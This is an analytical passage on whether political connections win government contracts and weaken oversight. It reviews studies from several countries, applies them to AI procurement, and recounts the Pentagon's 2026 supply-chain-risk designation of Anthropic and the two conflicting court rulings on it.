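Other researchers have used changes in political power or spending to get around the problem that firms choose their own connections. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013) studied company boards around the 1994 elections, when Republicans took control of Congress. According to Cumming and colleagues' summary, boards with ties to the winning party brought their firms more federal contracts. This approach is appealing because a director's party ties can suddenly gain or lose value while the firm stays the same. But a single election is weak evidence for a general rule, and a new majority may also want to buy different things.

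Cumming and colleagues also cite Witko (2011), who found that corporate political contributions increase the probability of receiving a US government contract. Studies of donations have to account for donors selecting themselves, a problem the close-election design tries to solve. Witko's result agrees in direction with the later work, which is a better source for the size of the effect.

Donors may also get contracts on better terms. Florida Atlantic University's *Political Donations Lead to Sweetheart Deals in Contracts* describes a "Sweetheart Index" that one research team built from contract terms that suit the supplier more obviously than the government. These include awards without competing bids, contracts that run for several years, and "cost-plus" contracts, under which the government pays the supplier's costs plus a fee. Firms with more connections were more likely to get such terms.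 Some of these terms have innocent uses. For example, a cost-plus contract makes sense for a product nobody has built before, because no firm could name a sensible fixed price. To detect favoritism, a researcher would therefore have to compare firms doing similar work.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 and the war in Afghanistan led to an unplanned increase in total defense contracts, from $170 billion in fiscal 2002 to $212 billion in fiscal 2003. In *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan (2023) used this increase to study which firms got the extra money. They found that defense contracts to firms that lobbied were about one third higher than contracts to firms that didn't.

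In a ProMarket article, Ağca and Igan give the changes behind that figure. Contract amounts grew by 47% after the shock for firms that lobbied and by 11% for other defense firms, a relative gain of about a third for the lobbying firms (1.47 ÷ 1.11 ≈ 1.32). Contracts grew by 40% for campaign donors and 12% for firms that didn't donate. They grew by 55% for firms whose directors had ties to the Pentagon or the armed forces and 14% for the rest. A typical defense firm had $1.9 million in contracts before the attacks, so lobbying was associated with roughly $660,000 in additional revenue.

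These are relative increases in money, so they aren't directly comparable with a 1.7-point change in a probability. They also don't prove that lobbying caused the gains. The 2015 draft of *The Lion's Share* argued that political activity led to contracts, rather than the reverse, because no firm could have prepared for the attacks. It also reported that contracts for connected firms almost doubled. By publication the estimate had fallen to a third, and the abstract says that the data "do not allow identification of a causal link".

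Caution was wise because the draft used each firm's lobbying over the whole of 2001, including the months after the attacks, to explain its contracts in fiscal 2003. Some firms may have started lobbying because they saw new money coming. Only 4% of the defense observations in the draft came from firms that lobbied, so the result also depends on a small and probably unusual group.

The study tested whether connected firms won larger contracts because they were better able to expand quickly in a war, and found the opposite pattern. The link between lobbying and larger contracts was strongest among smaller and less profitable firms, and where contracts received less scrutiny. This makes favoritism more plausible, although lobbyists may also have given officials useful information. *The Lion's Share* (2022), the working-paper version, says it could not rule this out.

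### Former officers and officials

Donations to members of Congress are an indirect route to a contract, because legislators don't usually choose suppliers. A former officer who knows people in a defense ministry is closer to the decision. In the defense part of their international sample, Cumming and colleagues found that employing former military personnel from the country awarding the contract was associated with awards about 40% larger. The difference was 88% for high-ranking officers and 26% for lower ranks.

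Influence would explain this difference between ranks, since a retired general knows more of the people who matter. Expertise may also explain part of it, and a company that can recruit a general is probably bigger in ways the controls miss. The paper tries to separate these explanations by looking at firms that lost a connected person to death or retirement, and it reports that the main results held up. Its sample contains no US awards, so the 40% is not an estimate for the Pentagon.

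Across all types of contracts, having a former employee of the awarding government was associated with a 31.3% larger award. That figure can't safely be applied to other countries because the effect varied so much with the quality of government. An increase of one standard deviation in a country's government effectiveness, a World Bank rating, cut the effect on contract value from 63.4% to 9.2%. Foreign firms benefited more than domestic ones (54% compared with 29%). The authors expected this because governments know less about foreign suppliers, which suggests that connections sometimes work by supplying information.

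The best US evidence on ties to the executive branch also suggests that connections help firms partly by giving them information. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, by Mara Faccio and a coauthor, traces the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate jobs. More than half of the 12,869 firms in the study had at least one of these people who had worked in an executive agency. Firms became more likely to receive contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left government within the previous two years. The authors interpret this as evidence that fresh knowledge is valuable.

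But recent knowledge and recent friendships lose their value at about the same time, so timing alone can't distinguish their effects. The same study found that simpler contracts signed after such an appointment were more likely to be renegotiated at a higher cost to the government. Expertise should matter least in simple contracts, so this result looks more like favoritism. It also agrees with Brogaard and colleagues' published finding that the advantage often comes after signing.

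### Evidence from other countries

The largest effects come from places where the politician controls the purchasing. In Brazil, mayors set the budget, appoint the officials who run tenders, and can declare emergencies that bypass normal bidding. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) applied the close-election method to mayoral races in 2008 and 2012 and followed the firms' local contracts for three years.

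The study covered three kinds of connected firm. For firms that had donated to a candidate, the candidate's narrow victory raised the probability of getting a contract by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 41%, a relative increase of 37%. For firms that had sold goods or services to the campaign, such as leaflets or fuel, the increase was 12 points, or 38%. For firms whose owners belonged to a party in the candidate's coalition, it was only 2 points, but the relative increase was 20% because few such firms had contracts to begin with. Among firms that did get contracts, the amounts, measured as a share of the town's budget, were 72% larger for donors, 39% larger for campaign suppliers and 40% larger for firms owned by coalition party members.

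The gains peaked two to three years after the election and faded as the next one approached. There was no sign of them before the vote. That timing is hard to explain by a firm's size or skill. The study found that campaign suppliers that gave more also received more, but it found no such relationship among donors that dealt with several towns, which makes a straightforward purchase of contracts less likely.

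The study has two main weaknesses. Its data include the firms that got contracts but not those that bid and lost, so it can't show whether connected firms won more of their bids or bid more often. The donor result is also less certain than the others. The preferred estimate uses candidates within about 20 points of the winning line and a fitted curve to estimate the jump at that line. Halving that range left the estimate almost the same, at 14 points, but it was no longer statistically significant.

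A ban on donations allows a different test of whether they win contracts. If they do, former donors should win fewer after the ban, while firms that won because of size or skill should win as many as before. *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, 2020) examines Lithuania, which banned corporate donations. Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto list the paper among research that associates political connections with gains for firms. A ban would still leave other ways to gain favor. Brazil banned corporate donations in 2015, but a printer who supplied a campaign cheaply, or an owner who joined the right party, would not have broken that rule.

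According to Cumming and colleagues, Schoenherr found that private firms in South Korea connected to elected officials received more government resources. Fazekas, Poltoratskaya and colleagues (2024) estimated connected firms' advantage in Bulgaria at 18–32%, using data on 150,000 published contracts. They identified connections from asset declarations, sanctions lists and offshore leaks, which should catch ties missing from donation records. In *Political Connections and Misallocation of Procurement Contracts*, Brugués, Brugués and Giambra (2018) used ownership records to match firms in Ecuador to individual bureaucrats. They found that connected firms were more likely to win discretionary contracts.

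The effect is in the same direction in all of these countries, but the Brazilian estimate for donors is several times the American estimate for an ordinary member of Congress. One possible reason is that Brazil has weaker institutions. Another is that a mayor runs the government that does the buying, while a member of Congress has to pressure other officials. The two explanations have different implications for an American company with connections in the White House, and these studies can't distinguish between them.

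### Where connections don't help

Political connections seem to help firms win some kinds of contracts and hurt their chances at others. The 2026 paper *Valuing Ideological Customer Capital* estimates how much US agencies care about suppliers' ideological traits as well as their offers. One trait is political alignment, meaning that a firm's politics match those of the buying office. Aligned firms were more likely to win contracts in office management but less likely to win them in transportation and logistics.

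In information technology, the industry closest to AI, the paper reports that firms with lower carbon emissions and firms with fewer women in leadership had a significant advantage. It does not single out political alignment for that industry, so a general finding about political connections may not apply to software.

The result is limited evidence against favoritism because a company's political alignment with an agency doesn't show whether its people have close friends there. Emissions and the share of women in leadership may also reflect other differences, such as the type of IT company an agency needs. For example, a firm that writes code emits less than one that makes hardware. The model may account for some of these differences, but it would be rash to conclude that technology buyers choose suppliers for their views on gender or climate.

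The effect of presidential politics also depends on which office is buying. In *Partisan Procurement*, Dahlström and colleagues examined US contracts from 2003 to 2015 and found that a change of party in the White House affected contract outcomes only in highly politicized parts of agencies.

Published research may also exaggerate the average effect, since journals are more interested in studies that find favoritism than in studies that find nothing. Ağca and Igan's estimate fell from nearly double to a third between the draft and the journal version. Still, tests based on elections, deaths and a war all found some advantage, in countries with very different governments, so connections very likely matter in at least some cases.

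### What carries over to AI

AI purchases have several features that accompanied larger effects of political connections in other procurement. The Pentagon buys much of its AI through agreements outside the normal competition rules, and its leaders want to buy quickly. In these respects, AI purchases resemble spending under the 2009 stimulus more than routine purchasing.

The small number of capable AI developers could make favoritism either harder or easier. An official can favor a friend with little harm to the agency when twenty firms offer nearly the same office furniture, but a bad choice is easier to notice when only four firms offer AI models and staff can try them all. But an agency can also give every major developer an award, as the Pentagon did in July 2025. A connection may then not change who wins, except by helping a firm that would otherwise have missed the list. It could still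 affect how soon a developer gets access to classified systems, what terms it has to accept, and how its agreement changes later. Since the published work on US contracts finds the advantage in renegotiation, those later changes deserve at least as much attention as the announcement of an award.

The political ties are different too. Most of the American estimates concern donations to members of Congress through company committees, which could give a candidate no more than $10,000 per election cycle. The 2015 draft by Brogaard and colleagues leaves out super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums but are barred from giving to campaigns, and the 2015 draft by Ağca and Igan leaves out most individual donations because they are more likely to reflect ideology. Both drafts could therefore count a founder as unconnected who gave millions personally, or who advised the president without giving anything.

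The closest parallels for ties to the executive are former officers, recent regulators and Brazilian mayors. The Strategic Management Society's *How quiet political connections drive corporate influence* describes one researcher's study of 14,849 contracts in 28 European countries. The researcher concluded that connections to unelected advisers, aides and administrative staff might work better than more visible ones. These people shape decisions but attract less scrutiny. None of the studies measures personal closeness to a president, which offers much more power than a tie to a junior aide but also brings far more publicity.

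There are also too few AI awards to show statistically whether connections help. Suppose firms without connections win a third of their bids and connections add two percentage points. A researcher would need about 9,000 bids from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional test. Even an advantage of 15 points, as large as the one for Brazilian donors, would require more than 160 bids from each group. The Pentagon's 2025 round produced four awards, so whether a winning developer had connections is almost no evidence for or against favoritism.

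The older studies still provide a starting estimate. For routine federal purchases of AI, it seems reasonable to expect a connection to shift a firm's chances by a few percentage points. For fast, discretionary deals in politicized offices, a shift of ten points or more would not be surprising, though that figure is a judgment based on the Brazilian results and the stimulus contracts, not a measurement. A stronger claim about a particular developer needs evidence from the purchase itself, such as a requirement that officials waived for one firm but not another, or messages explaining why they did so.

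## Do connected suppliers perform worse or take more risks?

There is good evidence that governments often get poor value from connected suppliers, although a firm can win contracts through its connections and still do careful work. The evidence on safety is more limited and mixed. Workers die more often at connected companies in China, but connected American companies seem to pollute no more than others, even though regulators punish them less.

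### Two explanations and what they predict

Connected firms may win contracts because officials do them favors or because officials know more about them. The first is called the rent explanation, because economists use "rent" to mean income that a firm wouldn't have earned in a fair competition. According to the second, the information explanation, officials can tell which of the suppliers they know are competent, and a supplier that values the relationship has a reason not to embarrass them.

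The two lead to different predictions about what happens after the award:

| | Rent explanation | Information explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Higher for the same work | The same or lower |
| Quality | The same or worse | Better, with fewer surprises |
| Changes after signing | More of them, in the supplier's favor | Fewer, because the two sides settle problems early |
| Inspections | Fewer, although there is more to find | Fewer, because there is less to find |
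| Effect of stricter oversight | Prices and quality improve | Little change |

Light inspection fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either without data on how often things went wrong. Both can also be true of the same firm.

### Cost, delay and quality

South Korea offers an unusually clean test. Its president appoints the heads of state-owned companies, which award many public contracts. After winning the December 2007 election, Lee Myung Bak gave many of these posts to alumni of his business school and former executives of the construction company where he had worked. *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions* (Schoenherr, 2019) compares how the same private builder performed for state companies run by someone in its chief executive's network and for those run by someone outside it.

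Contracts that went to connected builders were about 10 percentage points more likely to run into delays, financial problems or construction mistakes, and about 5 points more likely to have cost increases. In Schoenherr's 2017 draft, the whole difference comes from state companies whose newly appointed head belonged to the builder's own network. Their contracts with those builders were about 40 points more likely to run into these problems and 20 points more likely to have cost increases. The winning bids had looked normal compared with the project budgets.

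In the draft, Schoenherr also tries to separate the harm done by choosing the wrong builder from the harm done by failing to supervise a good one. He looked at contracts signed shortly before a connected boss took over, so the boss who chose the builder had no connection to it, but the one who supervised the work did. These contracts had no more delays or mistakes than others, although their costs still rose more often. He concludes that the bad outcomes came from choosing the wrong firm, and he roughly calculates that this choice caused three quarters of the waste.

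Schoenherr compares each builder's work for connected buyers with its work for other buyers. Builders did worse work for connected buyers because those buyers gave them jobs they couldn't handle, so his results don't show that connected builders are generally sloppy. The equivalent in AI would be an agency taking a model that is fine for office work and using it for something riskier because it trusts the developer.

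In the Czech Republic, connected firms charged more but didn't clearly build worse. Baránek and Titl (2024), in *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement*, estimate that favoritism raised contract prices by 6% of the expected cost and did not improve quality. As described in the 2020 draft, they matched the names of firms' owners and managers to lists of election candidates, then compared contract prices with engineers' cost estimates for the same projects. A firm charged the same public buyer more when the firm's party was in power than when it wasn't, which is hard to explain by the firm's skill.

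In their draft, Baránek and Titl test in two ways whether the higher prices paid for better work. First, they look at goods whose quality hardly varies, such as bricks and raw materials, and find that connected firms overcharged for these too. For construction, they use the wording of contracts to link each project to its later repairs. Projects by connected firms did slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

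The draft also suggests that officials favored these firms by tailoring contract descriptions to them, with little use of closed procedures. The contracts that connected firms won had longer and more complicated descriptions and attracted fewer bidders. In one Czech tender, a university required printers to produce their first page within a certain time of being switched on, which probably mattered to few people on campus.

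Projects partly funded by the European Union, which higher authorities therefore watched more closely, had less overpricing in the published article and none in the draft. This supports the rent explanation, since scrutiny shouldn't reduce the value of honest information. But EU-funded projects may differ from others in ways besides oversight, and the estimate of overpricing fell from 8% to 6% between the draft and publication.

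Two other studies also found that connections waste money. In *Political donations, public procurement and government efficiency*, Titl, De Witte and Geys (2021) found that Czech regions provided public goods less efficiently when firms that had donated to the ruling party won a larger share of contracts. They accounted for differences in quality and linked the lower efficiency to less open ways of awarding contracts. Brugués and colleagues estimate that higher prices and inefficient suppliers together wasted up to 8% of Ecuador's procurement budget.

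The American evidence is less direct. Ağca and Igan write that the smaller and less profitable firms that gained most from lobbying after 2001 had "limited ability to efficiently support the Pentagon's efforts". They judged this from characteristics such as size and profitability, not from what the firms later delivered, and a small company that loses money may still make the best product.

Brogaard and colleagues, who studied donations in close elections, reached different conclusions in successive drafts about what firms did with their contracts. In the 2015 draft, winning a contract increased a firm's patents by 5.8% over four years and citations of its patents by 5.3%. The 2016 draft reports a 17.9% increase in patents, but it also reports that connected firms were more likely to get contracts with weak monitoring and incentives. These terms reduced operating performance by 2.8% and output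 by 1.6 patents.

Both results can be right, because a contract can pay for research while its loose terms let the firm waste some of the money. But only the first relies on the chance outcomes of close elections. Officials choose how closely to monitor each contract, and they may monitor less when the work is hard to define in advance, so the difficulty of the projects, rather than lax terms, could explain the poor results.

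The published version concludes that renegotiating contracts on better terms makes connected firms more valuable. Its abstract no longer mentions innovation. An increase in firm value benefits shareholders but is weak evidence about the product the government received.

### Worker deaths, nuclear plants and pollution

All of this evidence concerns value for money, and a road's price doesn't determine whether it is safe. Studies of safety mostly look at regulators, who inspect firms, rather than at agencies that buy from them.

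In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied 276 publicly traded Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals and construction from 2008 to 2013. They called a company connected if one of its top managers had held a government post ranked at least as high as vice-mayor of its home city. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at the others.

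Connected companies were larger and more often state-owned, so Fisman and Wang adjusted for these differences. They also looked at companies that gained or lost a connected manager during the study. The death rate was still two to three times higher with a connection than without one. Their 2013 draft had estimated that it was five times higher, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

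Companies with connected managers made more money than others, which suggests the managers were not simply incompetent. Hidden deaths probably don't explain the result either, since connected firms could hide them more easily, which would make the true gap larger. Firms might hire well-connected managers when they are about to start dangerous projects, but Fisman and Wang doubt this because connected companies' share prices fell about 8% more than other companies' in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident. Investors would have been less surprised if the firm had hired the manager to deal with accidents. These arguments are reasonable, but the connections were not randomly assigned, and Fisman and Wang warn against reading the results as proof of cause.

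They think connections kept inspectors away. Among companies whose connections changed, the press reported major safety violations in 4.6% of the years when a company had neither connections nor deaths, and in none of the years when it had connections but no deaths. That difference could be chance (p = 0.11). The protection seems to have ended after a fatal accident, since the rates with and without connections were then almost identical, at about 16%.

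Fisman and Wang explain this with a model of an inspector's choice. Suppose a firm that skimps on safety has a probability *p* of a fatal accident in each of two periods, and that an accident in the first period brings enough scrutiny to prevent one in the second. The overall probability of an accident is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)*p* = *p*(2 − *p*).

Let *D* be the damage an accident does to the inspector's career, and *a* the burden of an inspection on the inspector, which is higher if the firm can make trouble. Even if the inspector is certain that the firm skimps, inspecting is worthwhile only when *a* is less than *p*(2 − *p*)*D*.

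With made-up values of 5% for *p* and 100 for *D*, the limit is 9.75. An inspector will therefore sometimes check an ordinary firm that costs 4 to inspect but never a connected firm that costs 12. If *D* doubles, the limit rises to 19.5, and the inspector will sometimes check the connected firm too.

Some Chinese provinces did something similar by passing "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of officials who missed their safety targets. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study period, the death rate later fell by 86% at connected companies and 30% at the others. The rules may not explain the whole decline, because deaths were falling across the sample and provinces chose when to adopt them. But the larger fall at connected companies matches the model's prediction.

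The model also predicted that connected firms would lose their extra profits and hire fewer former officials, but neither happened. Fisman and Wang suspect that the firms found another use for their connections. Where the rules applied, connected firms were about 15 percentage points less likely than others to be fined for pollution, although this estimate becomes uncertain in the strictest test. If they are right, holding officials responsible for one danger can shift carelessness to areas that nobody monitors.

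Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, found a related pattern at 63 privately run nuclear power plants in the United States, where institutions are stronger. They argue that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they will fight unwelcome decisions. In their model, large donors break more rules than small ones but are monitored less. They compared the plants' inspection records with the parent companies' political spending and found strong evidence for this prediction.

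That result is hard to reconcile with the information explanation, which implies that trusted firms should comply more. However, the study is observational, and large donors may differ from small ones in other ways. A rule violation also falls far short of a nuclear accident.

Regulators can be lenient for reasons other than donations. According to ProPublica's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, an inspector general concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had delayed action at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio partly to protect its owner's finances, though the commission's chairman disputed this conclusion. ProPublica also reports that large parts of the commission's guides adopt or endorse text written by the industry's trade group. The industry may have captured its regulator, or the regulator may have turned to the people who know most about reactors, and probably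 both are true to some extent.

A connected firm may be able to help change a rule instead of breaking it. ProPublica reported in 2026 that nuclear startups with Silicon Valley money and strong political connections were gaining influence over policy while the Trump administration rewrote thousands of pages of regulations. Studies that count violations would miss this kind of influence, because the firms would be complying with the new rules.

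The American study with the best design, *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021), used close elections to compare firms under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. It found no difference between connected firms and others in their emissions of regulated pollutants, or in how often the Environmental Protection Agency investigated them. But connected firms faced less enforcement and lower penalties, especially if their politicians could influence the regulators.

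So connected firms were treated more leniently but apparently didn't pollute more as a result. Perhaps they feared lawsuits, or had already bought pollution-control equipment and had little reason to turn it off. The results may also differ from those in China because gaining one more ally in Congress protects a firm far less than having a former vice-mayor on its board. The design measures only what changes when a firm gains a political connection, so it can't rule out a difference between firms that have been close to government for decades and firms that never were.

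### Britain's high-priority lane

The British government's purchasing of protective equipment in the spring of 2020 came close to a real-world test of the information explanation. The government needed masks, gowns and gloves for the COVID-19 pandemic faster than ordinary tendering could supply them, and more than 15,000 suppliers offered to help. Officials created a high-priority lane for offers passed on by ministers, members of Parliament, senior health staff and other officials, because they considered these offers more credible.

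The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, published the success rates that November in its *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*. In the lane, 47 of 493 suppliers (9.5%) won contracts, compared with 104 of the 14,892 outside it (0.7%). A referred supplier was almost fourteen times as likely to win one.

Like other raw comparisons, this ratio doesn't separate the quality of the offers from the advantage of being referred. Offers referred by ministers may have been better than the average offer without a referral, which was the premise of the lane. But officials also dealt with referred offers sooner, and an early answer was valuable in itself during a worldwide shortage. Two equally good suppliers could have had very different chances because one of them knew a member of Parliament. The auditors found that officials had not always recorded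 who made a referral, so in some cases nobody could check whether the recommendation was sound.

The National Audit Office reported in 2022 that 3.6 billion of the 31.5 billion items bought under the contracts, or 11%, were unsuitable for front-line use. That share covers purchases through both routes, so it doesn't show that referred suppliers did worse. The best-known failure did involve a referred supplier, Ayanda Capital. The health service decided not to use 50 million masks from Ayanda because they fastened with ear loops, which might not hold them tightly enough against the face.

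Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, took the government to court over Ayanda and another referred supplier, PestFix. In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the lane had broken the government's duty to treat bidders equally. The judge also thought both companies would very likely have won contracts without the lane, because they could supply such large quantities.

The court found the process unfair but didn't find that connections had decided these two awards. Ayanda and PestFix would probably have won with the same offers and no connections. The masks show a different problem. A recommendation from someone important doesn't replace checking the product, because a minister might know that a businessman is honest without knowing whether his masks fit.

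### Why AI is harder to judge

Hospital staff could see what was wrong with those masks by looking at the straps, badly built roads need repairs, and deaths in mines are counted. An agency that buys an AI model can quickly find out whether it summarizes documents well, but ordinary use won't reveal whether the developer protects the model against theft or how the model behaves in untested situations. Mines are the closest comparison, because a dangerous mine produces the same coal as a safe one until there is an accident.

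In Fisman and Wang's model, an inspector has less reason to check a firm when an accident is less likely or would do less harm to the inspector's career. This suggests that favoritism is more dangerous in AI procurement, because serious AI failures may be rare and may happen years after an official approved the purchase, in another agency or outside government. Officials would then be tempted to leave a powerful developer alone. The Chinese companies lost their protection after a death made the problem obvious, but the theft of a model might go unnoticed.

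There are also reasons to expect favoritism to do less harm among AI developers than in China. Developers sell similar models to millions of private customers, and researchers and journalists test those models in public, a kind of scrutiny that provincial chemical plants rarely face. A developer that skimped on safety because of its political connections would risk its whole business. But outsiders mostly test what a model says and does. They are much less able to inspect a developer's security or find out which releases it considered holding back.

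Most of the safety studies also examine regulators rather than buyers. An agency that only buys a product can't waive a fine, though it can still skip a test. The two roles overlap in AI, as when GSA tested Grok before listing it. The Czech results suggest that a check by someone outside the buying office would be harder to influence.

Together, the studies make it fairly likely that a well-connected AI developer would get easier terms and lighter checks than its rivals. It is much less certain that the developer would respond by taking less care, and the Clean Air Act result is a good reason not to assume that an American company would. The more likely danger is that, as in Korea, officials who trust the sellers would give a tolerable product a job it can't do safely.

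Officials' incentives would matter a great deal in that case. The Chinese rules penalized officials for overlooking a dangerous firm, whereas the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy penalizes them for being slow. An official who delays a purchase to run another test therefore takes an immediate career risk to prevent a failure that may never be traced back to the decision.

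## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the lawful-use clause

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in July 2025 and banned its products less than eight months later. Two federal courts have since reviewed the ban. They describe mostly the same events but disagree on whether officials were managing a risk or punishing a critic. The answer matters to other developers, who could conclude from the case that they should accept the government's contract terms, keep quiet, or build fewer safeguards into their models.

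### From supplier to security risk

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work with a looser usage policy than the commercial one. By January 2026 that policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Pentagon officials had not seen these restrictions as a security risk before the dispute. While they were in force, the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and then awarded it the July 2025 agreement, which was to run for two years and was worth up to $200 million.

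That fall, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. Officials told Anthropic that it would have to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand a general policy on January 9, 2026. In the Department of War's AI strategy, he gave his acquisition chief 180 days, or until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. He made no exception for restrictions that reflect a model's technical limits.

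Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that its two restrictions were of that kind. In a January 15 email to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, he wrote that the restrictions came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic doubted that Claude could run lethal weapons, and thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended if it were used for surveillance. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

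Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He never said that its models were unsafe or insecure. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act.

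Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to make the designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and that the Pentagon would move to "a better and more patriotic service".

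Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize Claude the day after. A State Department message instructed staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS". At least some of these agencies were dropping Claude over a restriction that could hardly have affected them, since a personnel office does not use autonomous weapons.

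Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo on Monday, March 2. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law, claimed a role in approving operations, become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and questioned how the military used Claude during active operations. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and told officials to write the ban into current and future contracts with defense suppliers.

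### Two statutes

Hegseth based the designation on two laws that both use the phrase "supply chain risk". Anthropic had to contest the designation in separate courts because challenges under the newer law go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense law drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
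| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons | Information technology that agencies buy or that suppliers use in work for them |
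| Notice to the supplier | The statute doesn't require it in advance | Required in advance unless there is an urgent security need |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026 |

Both laws require officials to find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the 2018 law is worded more broadly, so a supplier could be a risk under it without being one under the older law. This explains part of the courts' disagreement, but not why they also disagreed about the officials' motives.

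### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in California ruled that the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252 punished Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment test she used, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

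The dispute was mainly about motive. Lin relied on the officials' own words, including Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's repeated statements that the company's public comments were a reason to distrust it. She also noted that nobody in the government had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the disagreement.

The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. It pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and that officials had acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this argument because it tied the designation to that term two days before Amodei's public refusal.

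The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, however, because Anthropic was rejecting the term and publicly criticizing it in the same weeks. The breadth of the ban is better evidence. If the department had only wanted a model without restrictions, it could have switched suppliers with Anthropic's help. Telling a contractor to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military did not help it get such a model, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order that.

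Courts give the government more freedom to react to a supplier's speech when the government acts as a customer. Lin held that it had gone beyond that role by making a public example of Anthropic, which is a way of influencing other companies. Parloff's live coverage of her July 30 hearing, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), shows how far the government's argument might go. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

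Lin also found little evidence of a technical risk. In a March 17 declaration, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation. Anthropic answered that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, or see what users ask. To change Claude's behavior, it said, it would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test first. The government offered no evidence against this account, and Michael's next declaration, a week later, dropped the claim. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do something similar, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

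The procedure was also flawed. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, so he was judging how dangerous the company was while negotiating with it. The record did not show which milder measures the department had considered.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

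### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the April order in which the same three judges had refused to suspend the ban. In that order, the judges had already traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal.

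The main legal question in September was whether the 2018 law covers a supplier that limits its product openly and without hostile intent. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao decided that it does, writing that the law depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, explains their reasoning. The judges took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires secrecy or a bad motive.

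This reading has some support, because Congress wrote "adversary" in the 2010 law and "any person" in the 2018 law. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and a general phrase in that position usually takes some of its meaning from the items before it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the law in that second way in her dissent. She concluded from the text and legislative history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a system. She objected that, under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to count as a manipulator. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

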